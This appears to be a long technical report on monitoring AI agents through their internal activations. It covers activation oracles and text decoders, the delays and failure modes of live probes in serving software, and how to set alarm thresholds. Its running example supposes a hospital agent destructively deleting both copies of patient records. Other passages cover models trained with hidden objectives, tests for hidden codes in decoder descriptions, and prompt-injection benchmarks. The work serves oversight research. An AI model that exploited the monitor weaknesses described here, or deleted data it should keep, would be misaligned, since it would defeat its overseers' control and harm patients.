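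More controversially, the paper likens the patterns that the lens reads to the human mind's "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously available throughout the brain. This is thought to depend on signals that loop back, whereas a standard language model passes signals through its layers in one direction. Gurnee and colleagues reply that many successive layers may do the same job as loops, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say that the paper changed during their discussions with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Whether the comparison holds matters little for monitoring, which requires only that the words help to predict behaviour.

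### Asking questions about an activation

Unlike an NLA or the Jacobian lens, an *activation oracle* lets an operator ask questions about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations from another model along with a question, such as "What is the assistant's goal?", and answer in words.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, software changes the oracle's own activation h at that token to

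h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation from the model under study and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. This adds the direction of v, scaled to the size of the oracle's own activation. The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

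The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the models' internals. On three of four kinds of task, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that used only the models' outputs. But the oracle was still wrong about four times in five on the secret words, so its answers could only suggest what to investigate.

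A question can also prompt the oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles and asked one about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Simply rewording the questions shifted test scores by up to 10%. The researchers therefore give more weight to ideas that an NLA produces unprompted.

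Later work has improved these decoders without making them dependable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) gave oracles better training conversations and activations from more layers. It reports marginal gains in capability, though the oracles became easier to use. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe how further training had changed a model's activations, and recovered the secret word for most of its test models. This could help an auditor compare a new version of an agent with the old one before deployment.

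### What the decoder already knows

A text decoder can answer correctly without revealing anything about the internal processing of the model whose activations it decodes. It might recover the prompt from the activation and answer from that, or it might use its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for both in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* "Privileged" means that someone can get the information only by looking inside the model. They studied two forerunners of the activation oracle, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model and has that model continue a prompt.

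The first experiment used questions from earlier studies of these decoders, such as which currency a country uses. The researchers gave an ordinary language model the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1, it answered 64% of them correctly, the same as LIT and far more than the 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral, it scored higher than both. So these questions can't show whether a decoder gets information from the activations that wasn't in the prompt.

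In the second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. A language model that saw only this reconstructed text did about as well as LIT on most of the questions, so LIT could have succeeded just by recovering the prompt.

The third experiment used facts that only the model under study had learned. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the model on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a decoder could guess a person's country from their name. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third version used entirely made-up names and attributes.

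| Version | LIT's accuracy on country | Language model without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Names and attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

With the shuffled data, the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than those the model had learned. In a final test, the researchers taught the made-up facts to the decoder instead of the model under study. The model's activations should have contained none of these facts, but LIT still gave the made-up answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so luck may explain some of these answers, but none of them could have come from the model under study.

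Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles, which have more varied training. The oracles were about 14% accurate on open models, where an untrained decoder was about 5% accurate, and 35% accurate on Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles can extract some facts that appear only in the other model's weights, but they miss most of them.

The hidden-objective test of NLAs leaves a similar doubt. The model under study had learned about its scorers' biases from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, and some of the NLA's descriptions named that study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so it had also learned from those documents and could have named the study without reading it from the activations. An auditor can use the clue whichever network it came from. The source matters more for a live readout, because the operator needs to know what information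 the agent is using now, not just what it once learned.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence that descriptions can do more than repeat the prompt. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or when a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an operator with a stronger language model might not need the activations for such questions.

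Forecasting a model's behaviour is even harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study by Karvonen and colleagues, which compared several ways of predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript.

### Checking a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions by comparing their claims with the text the model had read. False claims were common. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but the effect varied too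 much to show whether any individual claim was true. These patterns come only from claims about the text, because nobody has a way to check claims about what a model was "thinking".

The researchers also looked for a hidden code between the two halves of the NLA. If the verbalizer had hidden information in its choice or order of words, rewriting a description without changing its meaning should have severely reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly.

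In their most direct check, the researchers edited a description to see whether the model's answer would change. A system prompt had led Opus 4.6 to expect a reward for even numbers, so it gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests the description captured something that influenced the answer, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

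*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for judging each claim in a description separately. A description that allows the activation to be rebuilt well may still contain one invention among several accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones. Using these briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using them throughout made the descriptions vague, which also avoids false claims.

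The decoder in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. People can inspect the reconstruction, so fabricated details are easier to spot. But the operator of a live agent already has the source text, so the method is less suited to finding what the agent left unsaid.

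### Where text decoders have run

So far, text decoders have been used mainly for audits and research. Anthropic applied NLAs to Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release and, according to Bazzani and Mossing, also used them while training Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.6 audit included some conversations with real users, but only as recordings for comparison. Researchers have run the Jacobian lens on test scenarios and recorded transcripts, and activation oracles on models built for experiments. None of these studies describes a text decoder that monitored an agent in deployment and could stop it, whereas Google has added probes to its public Gemini models.

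An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing averages over many tokens would take less computation, but Bazzani and Mossing found that this made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at one point in the transcript. The Jacobian lens needs only one multiplication by a fixed matrix per layer. Gurnee and colleagues say it could easily flag transcripts for review at scale, but don't claim it would be sufficient for monitoring.

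### What a live version would have to report

An administrator at the hospital who reads "the agent plans to delete both copies" would need to know how often such sentences are true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles that were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The oracles' stated confidence wasn't useful for judging whether their answers were right. In one example, an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one.

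Asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness, worked much better. In that example, 75% of the samples agreed on the right answer, but only 10% agreed on the wrong one. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the method. With more labelled data, the researchers could get similarly good calibration from a single answer by rescaling the probability the oracle had assigned to it.

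The most accurate method was to give the oracle a list of 20 possible words and compare the probability it assigned to each. The hospital could do the same with "delete one copy", "delete both copies" and "merge the records". But a list limits the decoder to possibilities someone has already thought of, which removes the main advantage of a text decoder over a probe.

Agreement between samples isn't proof either. Twenty answers from the same decoder can all reflect the same mistaken background knowledge. The hospital would therefore have to compare readings with what its own agent went on to do in test runs. An invented display might show the following:

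| Part of the readout | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | "Plans to delete both copies" |
| Agreement | 15 of 20 samples |
| Past accuracy at this level of agreement | 60% of readings were right in test runs of this version of the agent |
| Coverage | 5 of the last 200 tokens, at one layer |
| Recurrence | The same claim at 3 of those 5 tokens |
| Claims checked against the agent's input | 2 true, 1 false |

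For the Jacobian lens, the display would also need to show how often a word such as "fake" appears in harmless runs. The lens's percentages compare words with one another and don't measure how likely the agent is to take any particular action. A display for any of these decoders needs to show when the decoder has no reliable reading. Activation oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and a fluent guess may persuade an administrator more easily than a doubtful score would.

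## How quickly a reading must arrive

A forecast that the hospital's agent will delete both copies of each record helps prevent the deletion only if it arrives while there is still time to stop it. *Lead time* is the gap between the first reliable reading and the last moment when a person or program can prevent the act. A reading that comes after that moment can help only with the clean-up.

The last moment to stop an action usually comes before the action does harm. If a database can't cancel a command, that moment is when the agent's software sends it. For a robot moving toward an obstacle, it is when the remaining distance equals the robot's stopping distance.

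### Where the time goes

Software first captures the activation by copying it out of the running network, and a decoder turns it into a score. Many alarm policies then use *smoothing*, which means waiting for several readings so that one odd score doesn't stop the agent. Each of these steps delays the reading and shortens the lead time. The remaining time has to be long enough for a person or program to decide what to do and for the response to take effect.

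Suppose the hospital's agent writes a token every 26 milliseconds (ms), and the database receives the deletion command one second after the first sign of it in the activations. With invented but plausible figures, the delays might be:

| Stage | Software holds the command | An administrator stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Decoding | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Smoothing | 78 ms | 78 ms |
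| Decision | 1 ms | 20,000 ms |
| Response | 52 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 133 ms | 21,080 ms |

The reliable reading arrives after 80 ms, so the lead time is 920 ms. The software needs only 53 ms of it, while the administrator would be about 20 seconds too late.

The smoothing delay arises because the hospital averages the last five readings and raises the alarm only when the average exceeds 0.70. If the scores jump from 0.20 to 0.95, the average climbs to 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and then 0.80, so the alarm goes off three tokens after the first high score. A jump that lasted only three tokens would not trigger the alarm.

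Smoothing takes longer when readings are further apart, as they are in most robots. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor raises the alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames in a row. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a failure detector that produces one score for each chunk of movements, in about 3 ms, and compares the highest score so far with the threshold. This avoids the wait, but one mistaken score is enough to cause a false alarm. *VLA-FAIL* includes a signal that needs no smoothing, so it can warn early. The paper tests several rival methods only on recordings, because they drew 32 samples for each reading and were too slow to run live.

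Published lead times often leave out part of the delay. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the detection time as the moment the score first crosses the threshold, and the failure time as the moment the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls badly enough to need help. The gap between them does not account for the time needed to deliver the alarm or act on it. Li and colleagues recommend measuring lead time after processing and delivery, and reporting false alarms alongside it.

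The failure time is also partly a matter of judgement. In *SAFE*, annotators marked the failure a few seconds after a robot froze, or after it had missed its grasp several times. Those are sensible times for a person to take over, but each second the annotators waited added a second to the detector's apparent warning time.

### Matching activations to requests

Capturing an activation is simple when a model handles one request at a time, but serving software usually processes many requests together in a *batch* to make full use of the chips. Each layer then produces one table with a row for every token in the batch. The rows aren't labeled, and the batch changes at every step as requests arrive and finish.

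Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source tool that runs probes inside this kind of software. At each step, Undercurrent reads the order of the requests in the batch, how many tokens of each the model has already processed, and how many it is processing now. It then counts through the rows. Suppose the hospital agent's prompt has 880 tokens and the model has already processed 900 tokens of that request. The batch also contains the start of a travel question and an essay request whose prompt is complete:

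| Row | Request | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital agent | 21st token of its output |
| 2 | Travel question | 1st token of the prompt |
| 3 | Travel question | 2nd token of the prompt |
| 4 | Travel question | 3rd token of the prompt |
| 5 | Essay | 1st token of the output |

If the hospital agent finishes, row 1 may hold the travel question at the next step. A tool that still used the old order could then stop the wrong user's request.

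The tool also has to copy the right numbers. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the layers of Llama-type models return two lists whose sum is the activation most probes use. If the tool copied only the first list, the probe would still return a score, even though the input would be unlike anything in its training. Khatri tested for this mistake by running the same small models in vLLM and in a simpler program and checking that the captured values agreed to within 0.1%.

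### Waiting for the probe or letting the agent continue

Undercurrent can run each probe inline, where the model waits for the result, or asynchronously, where copies of the activations go into a queue. An inline probe can let the request continue, flag it or abort it.

An inline probe that hangs would freeze the agent, so the operator can set a time limit, such as 250 ms, and choose whether the software then *fails open*, letting the agent proceed without a reading, or *fails closed*, stopping the request. Khatri considers failing open appropriate for monitoring quality, and failing closed for cases where unchecked output is worse than a truncated answer. The hospital would probably want deletion commands to fail closed, even though a broken probe would then halt the whole clean-up.

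Even with a time limit, waiting for one probe in vLLM stalls every request in the batch. After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent by default drops the limit, waits as long as the probe takes, and logs a warning, so an operator who relies on the limit has to notice that warning.

Asynchronous probes can fall behind the model. Each probe has a queue for each request, which holds 32 activations by default. When a queue is full, Undercurrent can discard the oldest activation, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested these options with a probe that took 100 ms per activation, about twice as long as the model took to write a token. With either discard option, the model kept its normal speed and the probe processed about half of the 1,008 activations. With the wait option, the probe processed all of them, but the model wrote at less than half its normal speed.

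A live alarm should usually discard the oldest activations, because the operator needs to know the agent's current state. But if half the activations are missing, a signal that lasts one token has roughly an even chance of being missed. A display should show how many readings it has lost, since a gap could otherwise look like a safe score.

Even an inline abort may take effect late. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for aborted requests, so Khatri expects the model to generate at least one extra token after an abort, and a few under heavy load. If the probes run in a separate process from the model, their verdict can arrive up to one step later.

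An extra token generated before the abort arrives is harmless in the middle of a sentence, but it could complete a deletion command. The hospital should therefore hold each command at a separate check between the agent and the database until the probe clears it. The abort can then arrive a few tokens late without the command reaching the database.

### How much delay the reading adds

Khatri estimates the delay that inline probes add to each step as

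added delay ≈ sum over all inline probes of m × (t_c + t_p)

where m is the number of activations a probe reads in that step, t_c is the time to capture one activation, and t_p is the time the probe spends on it. The size of the agent's model doesn't appear in the formula, though bigger models often have longer activations to copy and multiply.

Khatri ran eight small neural-network probes, each reading one activation per token, on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Each reading took about 0.16 ms, so the eight probes added about 1.28 ms, or 2.7%, to a step of about 47 ms. This counts only the time spent inside the probes. The model's overall speed varied too much between runs to show any clear effect from the probes.

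These measurements come from a laptop's ordinary processor, and Khatri did not measure the overhead on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models. A GPU completes each step faster, so the same probes would take up a larger share of the step. If they still took 1.28 ms, they would add about 5% to a 26 ms step, not counting the time to copy activations off the GPU.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured the overhead of copying a model's activations without running a probe on them. Copying one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model added no measurable delay with one request at a time, and 0.067% with eight. One pass through the network took about 26 ms. The copies used 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on the length of the text.

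*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a more complete test that combined capture and decoding on a large model. The probe was built into two serving programs. With 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, it added less than 0.5% to the time per token. Running it on the prompt as well delayed the first token of the answer by about 1% to 2%.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports similarly small delays from a probe that reads every layer once, just before the model starts to write. Across six models with up to 70 billion parameters, the probe added less than 0.7 ms, while processing the prompt took 10 to 100 ms.

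Capture slows the model substantially when an operator copies much more data or makes the model wait for every copy. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, copied activations from every layer of three models on an H100, a data-centre GPU. With an existing tool that made the model wait, the first token took 152 to 252 ms, compared with 12 to 34 ms without capture. Their own tool, which copies in the background, added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second.

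Copying in the background works only while the connection between the GPU and the main memory can keep up. When it can't, the operator has to slow the model down or leave some requests unobserved. When Yu and colleagues recorded 325 points in the network during prompt processing, overhead exceeded 570%. A probe that reads one layer needs a tiny fraction of that data.

### A robot that has to brake

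For a robot, every delay becomes a distance. If it moves at speed v, continues for a time t before braking, and then slows down at a constant rate a, it travels

v × t + v² / (2a)

before it stops. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Capture, decoding, smoothing and an automatic decision take 0.3 seconds in total. The robot covers 0.30 m during the delay and 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, or 0.55 m altogether.

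If a person has to confirm the stop and takes another 1.5 seconds, the delay rises to 1.8 seconds and the robot travels 1.80 + 0.25 = 2.05 m before stopping. The automatic stop would halt the robot 45 cm short of someone standing one metre away, but the confirmed stop would come too late.

At this speed, the robot travels 3 mm while a 3 ms decoder runs. If readings arrive every 0.1 seconds and the alarm policy waits for two more after the first high one, the robot travels 20 cm during the wait. If a new reading comes only with each half-second chunk, it travels a metre under the same policy. Engineers could shorten the stopping distance much more with frequent readings and an automatic stop than with a faster probe.

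The example assumes that the signal appears as soon as the hazard does and that the brakes respond immediately. It also assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't always true of a robot carrying something heavy.

### A decoder that writes sentences

Text decoders are much slower than probes because they need a pass through a network for every token they write. Gao measured 26 ms per pass for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 100-word description would take 100 × 26 ms = 2.6 seconds if each word were one token. Many words are more than one token, so the real figure would be somewhat higher. A description of 500 tokens would take 13 seconds.

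The hospital's agent might write 1,000 tokens while planning a clean-up, which takes 26 seconds at the same speed. A text decoder that described every token, one after another, would take 2,600 seconds, or about 43 minutes. If the agent issues five database commands and the decoder runs only before each of them, the checks take 13 seconds. A text decoder therefore suits checks before consequential actions better than checks on every token. The hospital could use a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute runs on every token and the text decoder runs only when the probe flags a token or a deletion is about to run.

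A text decoder running alongside the agent would save those 13 seconds, but its descriptions would be out of date. By the time it had described one activation in 100 words, the agent would have written another 100 tokens and might have changed its plan. A database command can be delayed by 2.6 seconds until the description is ready, which solves this problem, but the robot would travel 2.6 m in that time before it began to brake.

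### Early guesses and late certainty

An operator could gain lead time by acting on earlier readings, but these are often less certain. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes an experiment that used 500 openings of answers that were still safe. The probe scored the end of each opening, and the model then finished each answer eight times. A separate model judged about 2% of the completed answers unsafe among the openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43% among those with the highest.

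The early score clearly helps predict the rest of the answer. But stopping the model at every opening in the highest-scoring group would have prevented more safe answers than unsafe ones. In ordinary traffic, safe answers would probably make up an even larger share of those stopped, because most of the test openings came from answers that had originally become unsafe.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how readings improve over an agent's run. They trained a linear probe for each round of interaction to predict whether a small language-model agent would fail its task. For one agent in a simulated online shop, AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third and above 0.92 later on. For another agent in a crafting game, it was already 0.86 in the first round. Waiting for the third round would help in the shop but waste time in the game. It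 would also miss more than a third of the runs, because they ended within two rounds.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that early predictors mostly detect hard tasks, which gives some reason to doubt the early figures. In one collection of coding runs, a predictor based only on how often the same model failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. It used no information about the run in progress, so it scored exactly 0.5 when the comparison was limited to runs of the same model on the same task.

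In that fairer comparison, a predictor that read the record of the run had an AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. Probes on the activations of two other models averaged 0.509 and 0.513 over the first ten turns. The probes could have missed a weak signal, but for one of the models the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55.

Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks unseen in training, but they compared runs across tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the probes' early success. As with the robots' failure detectors, a warning that reflects only task difficulty is useful mainly before a run starts.

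Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how accurate an early reading would have to be for stopping runs to save a worthwhile amount of computation. In one set of tests, it would have needed an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 within the same task. The hospital might accept a less accurate reading if the alternative were losing patient records. A specific plan, such as deleting both copies, may also be easier to detect early than failure in general, which can have causes that arise only after the run begins.

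Engineers can choose how far ahead a monitor should look. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors on written records of agents' runs, without activations, to predict failure within a set number of further steps. Looking further ahead consistently gave more lead time. On some tasks it also reduced the share of failures the monitor caught, because the training labels marked many early steps as dangerous before anything had gone wrong.

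A later reading can be more or less accurate than an earlier one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that before a model wrote any reasoning, probes could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it would call a tool, but that their accuracy dropped significantly while it reasoned. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a probe predicting whether a model would refuse a request was weak through most of the prompt and much stronger near the end.

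For decisions like these, the end of the prompt may be the best time to take a reading. If the hospital's agent then writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its command, the reading comes 13 seconds before the command, which is enough time for a text decoder to write 100 words. The agent's intention could still change during that reasoning, so the probe should take another reading just before the command runs.

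### Actions that software can undo

These limits are all looser if the action is reversible. Suppose the hospital's database marks records as deleted but keeps them for 24 hours. The monitor then has a day to prevent permanent loss, rather than one second. An asynchronous probe or a slow text decoder would be fast enough, and an administrator would have time to read the affected records. The hospital could also wait for later, more reliable readings, because letting a bad command run for a few minutes would do much less harm.

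*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that raises an alarm during the run and returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint before it delivers its answer. This works as long as the mistake hasn't affected anything outside the run, but returning to a checkpoint can't recall an email the agent has already sent to a patient.

Missing records can cause harm even if they can be restored later. A doctor who opens a patient's file while the record is missing may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. The deadline in that case is when someone first needs the missing record, which could be well before the 24 hours are over. Operators therefore need to know how soon an action starts to have effects they can't undo, as well as whether the software has an undo function.

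Engineers can sometimes add a delay. An email system that holds messages for 30 seconds gives a monitor 30 more seconds to act, with little inconvenience to most users. The hospital could delay bulk deletions in the same way and let single corrections through immediately.

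## From a score to an alarm, and from an alarm to an action

A delay on bulk deletions gives the hospital time to act on a reading, but the hospital still has to decide which readings should raise an alarm and what should happen when one does. A probe's test results aren't enough to answer either question, because the answers also depend on how rare harmful tasks are, how many times the probe checks each task, and how the agent behaves after an interruption.

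### When harm is rare

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's tasks is harmful, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million tasks would produce these alarms:

| | Tasks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

hD / (hD + (1 − h)F)

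where h is the share of tasks that are harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the share only to about 1.0%, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless tasks. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Tests tend to hide this problem because they contain a much larger share of harmful cases than ordinary work does. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave one agent a secret, such as an access token, and had a second agent press for it over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent, Qwen3-32B, often refused several times and then gave in. A linear probe read its activations just before each reply or tool call. The probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret, and flagged 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent never gave in.

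In this test, about 2% of the calls were leaks, and 24% of the probe's alarms were correct. If only 1 in 10,000 calls were a leak and the probe's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.15% of its alarms would be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what each alarm does. 10,000 alarms in a million tasks may cause little disruption if each one only triggers a quick automated check, but if each one stops the agent, the alarms could easily do more harm than they prevent.

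### Many checks in one task

A probe that reads every command has many chances to raise a false alarm during a single task. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the chance grows quickly:

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

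Checks on the same task are seldom independent. If the hospital's probe has learned to respond to large tables, a clean-up of a large table may raise every score. According to Gao, however the checks depend on each other, the false-alarm rate for the whole task lies between p, the rate per check, and n × p, where n is the number of checks, and can't exceed 100%. Ten checks at 5% could interrupt as few as 5% of harmless tasks, if the same tasks set off every check, or as many as 50%, if no task sets off more than one. The hospital can't tell from the rate per check where in this range it will be, so it has to count alarms over whole tasks.

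Raghav did this for the conversations in which the agent kept its secret, which had a median of 23 checks each. If the checks were independent, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per check would produce at least one false alarm in about 69% of these conversations. The measured figure was 59%, because the false alarms clustered in some conversations.

Halting the agent at every alarm from the probe would have stopped most of the conversations in which the agent did nothing wrong. A threshold strict enough to interrupt only about 5% of these harmless conversations caught 10 of the 38 leaks, or 26%. Raghav chose this threshold on the test data to show the trade-off, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results. A threshold chosen on the probe's training data interrupted 29% of the harmless conversations.

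### One limit for a whole run

An operator can avoid the compounding problem by using whole runs to set the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A separate model scores the text for safety at every step, and the monitor raises the alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. A safe run counts as a false alarm if this happens at any step, so the limit on false alarms already allows for the number of checks. The researchers set the threshold from labelled safe runs, using methods closely related to conformal prediction.

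They used this rule to look for wrong solutions to maths problems and for harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within the limit. They also compared this simple threshold rule with e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a separate statistical model for each step and accumulates evidence over the run. On the maths problems, e-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the threshold rule, which typically raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution.

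The quality of the score made a large difference. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions by a small Mistral model, while scores based on Mistral's own confidence in its words caught about half.

The operator can instead use the same method to limit missed detections, by setting the threshold using harmful runs and accepting however many false alarms result. This would suit a hospital that considers a lost patient record much worse than a delay, provided it has enough examples of harmful runs.

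Another way to handle many checks is to require evidence from several steps. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built from readable rules, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed". At each step, software checks which rules match and updates a running total that works like a gambler's winnings.

Suppose that at each step of a harmless run, the chance that the rules fire is at most 20%, whatever happened before. Software starts the total at 1, then multiplies it by 2.5 at each step when the rules fire and by 0.625 when they don't. For a harmless run, the expected multiplier is at most 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of ever going off in a harmless run, however long the run. Starting from 1, three firings in a row bring the total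 to 15.6, and a fourth brings it to 39 and sets off the alarm.

On coding tasks, the monitor stopped failing runs early, which saved 34% of the tokens that a small agent would otherwise have processed. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. That rate may be reasonable for saving computation on an agent that, like this one, seldom succeeds, but the hospital would find it hard to accept for routine work.

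### Why a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases

In the first section, the hospital took the highest score from each of 99 harmless runs, sorted these scores from lowest to highest, and set its threshold at the 95th. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average over all the sets of 99 runs it might have collected. But the hospital has only one set, and if that set happens to contain few high scores, the threshold will be too low and will cause too many false alarms for as long as the hospital uses it.

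A stronger guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the threshold the hospital actually chose has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Gao shows how many harmless cases this takes. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases and raises the alarm only for scores above it. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores. Each case has a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5%, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.85% for 59, so the hospital needs at least 59.

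For a limit of α and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the requirement is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, stricter limits quickly become expensive:

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the opening example, half of the alarms would be correct at a rate of 0.009%, but setting a limit that low would take about 33,000 cases. The formula Schirmer and colleagues use implies that a hospital that wants only the average guarantee can set a 5% limit with 19 cases.

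The cases must be independent and come from the same kind of work as the tasks the monitor will check. Ten attempts at one clean-up count as one case, because they share the same tables and instructions. With 59 cases, the hospital has to set its threshold at the highest score from a harmless case, which may be too high for the monitor to catch anything. It could use the second-highest score if it had 100 cases.

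The same calculation applies to missed detections if the hospital uses harmful cases instead of harmless ones. Its 50 harmful commands are too few to certify a 5% limit on misses, even if they are all independent.

### Gao's audit of activation alarms

Gao combines these requirements into a list of eight things that a claim about a monitor must specify. For the hospital, they might be:

| Item | Question | The hospital's answer |
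|---|---|---|
| Target | What does the score predict? | Whether the agent will delete records it should keep |
| Observability | What could a monitor see at that moment without activations? | The instruction, the tables, and earlier commands and results |
| Identity | Which cases are too closely related to appear in both training and test data? | All attempts at the same clean-up |
| Timing | When does the probe take its reading? | Before the command reaches the database |
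| Unit | What does one alarm interrupt? | A whole clean-up, however many commands it contains |
| Comparator | What does the probe have to beat? | A text classifier trained on the same runs |
| Calibration | Which cases and which rule set the threshold? | 100 harmless clean-ups kept out of training, with 95% confidence |
| Cost | What do the monitor and its alarms cost? | Computing time, the administrator's time and delayed work |

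Changing any of these answers changes the claim. A false-alarm rate per command, for example, can't stand in for a rate per clean-up.

Gao applied the list to four settings. Two used existing data: the high-stakes messages from the study by McKenzie and colleagues, and a set of requests for which a monitor had to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse. For the other two, Gao fixed the procedure before seeing the test results. The first was AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, where the monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received the hidden instructions and predicted whether the agent would follow them. The second was a set of tasks in a web-based customer database, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would fail.

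Gao set each threshold on separate data, with 95% confidence, for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%:

| Setting | What the monitor used | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
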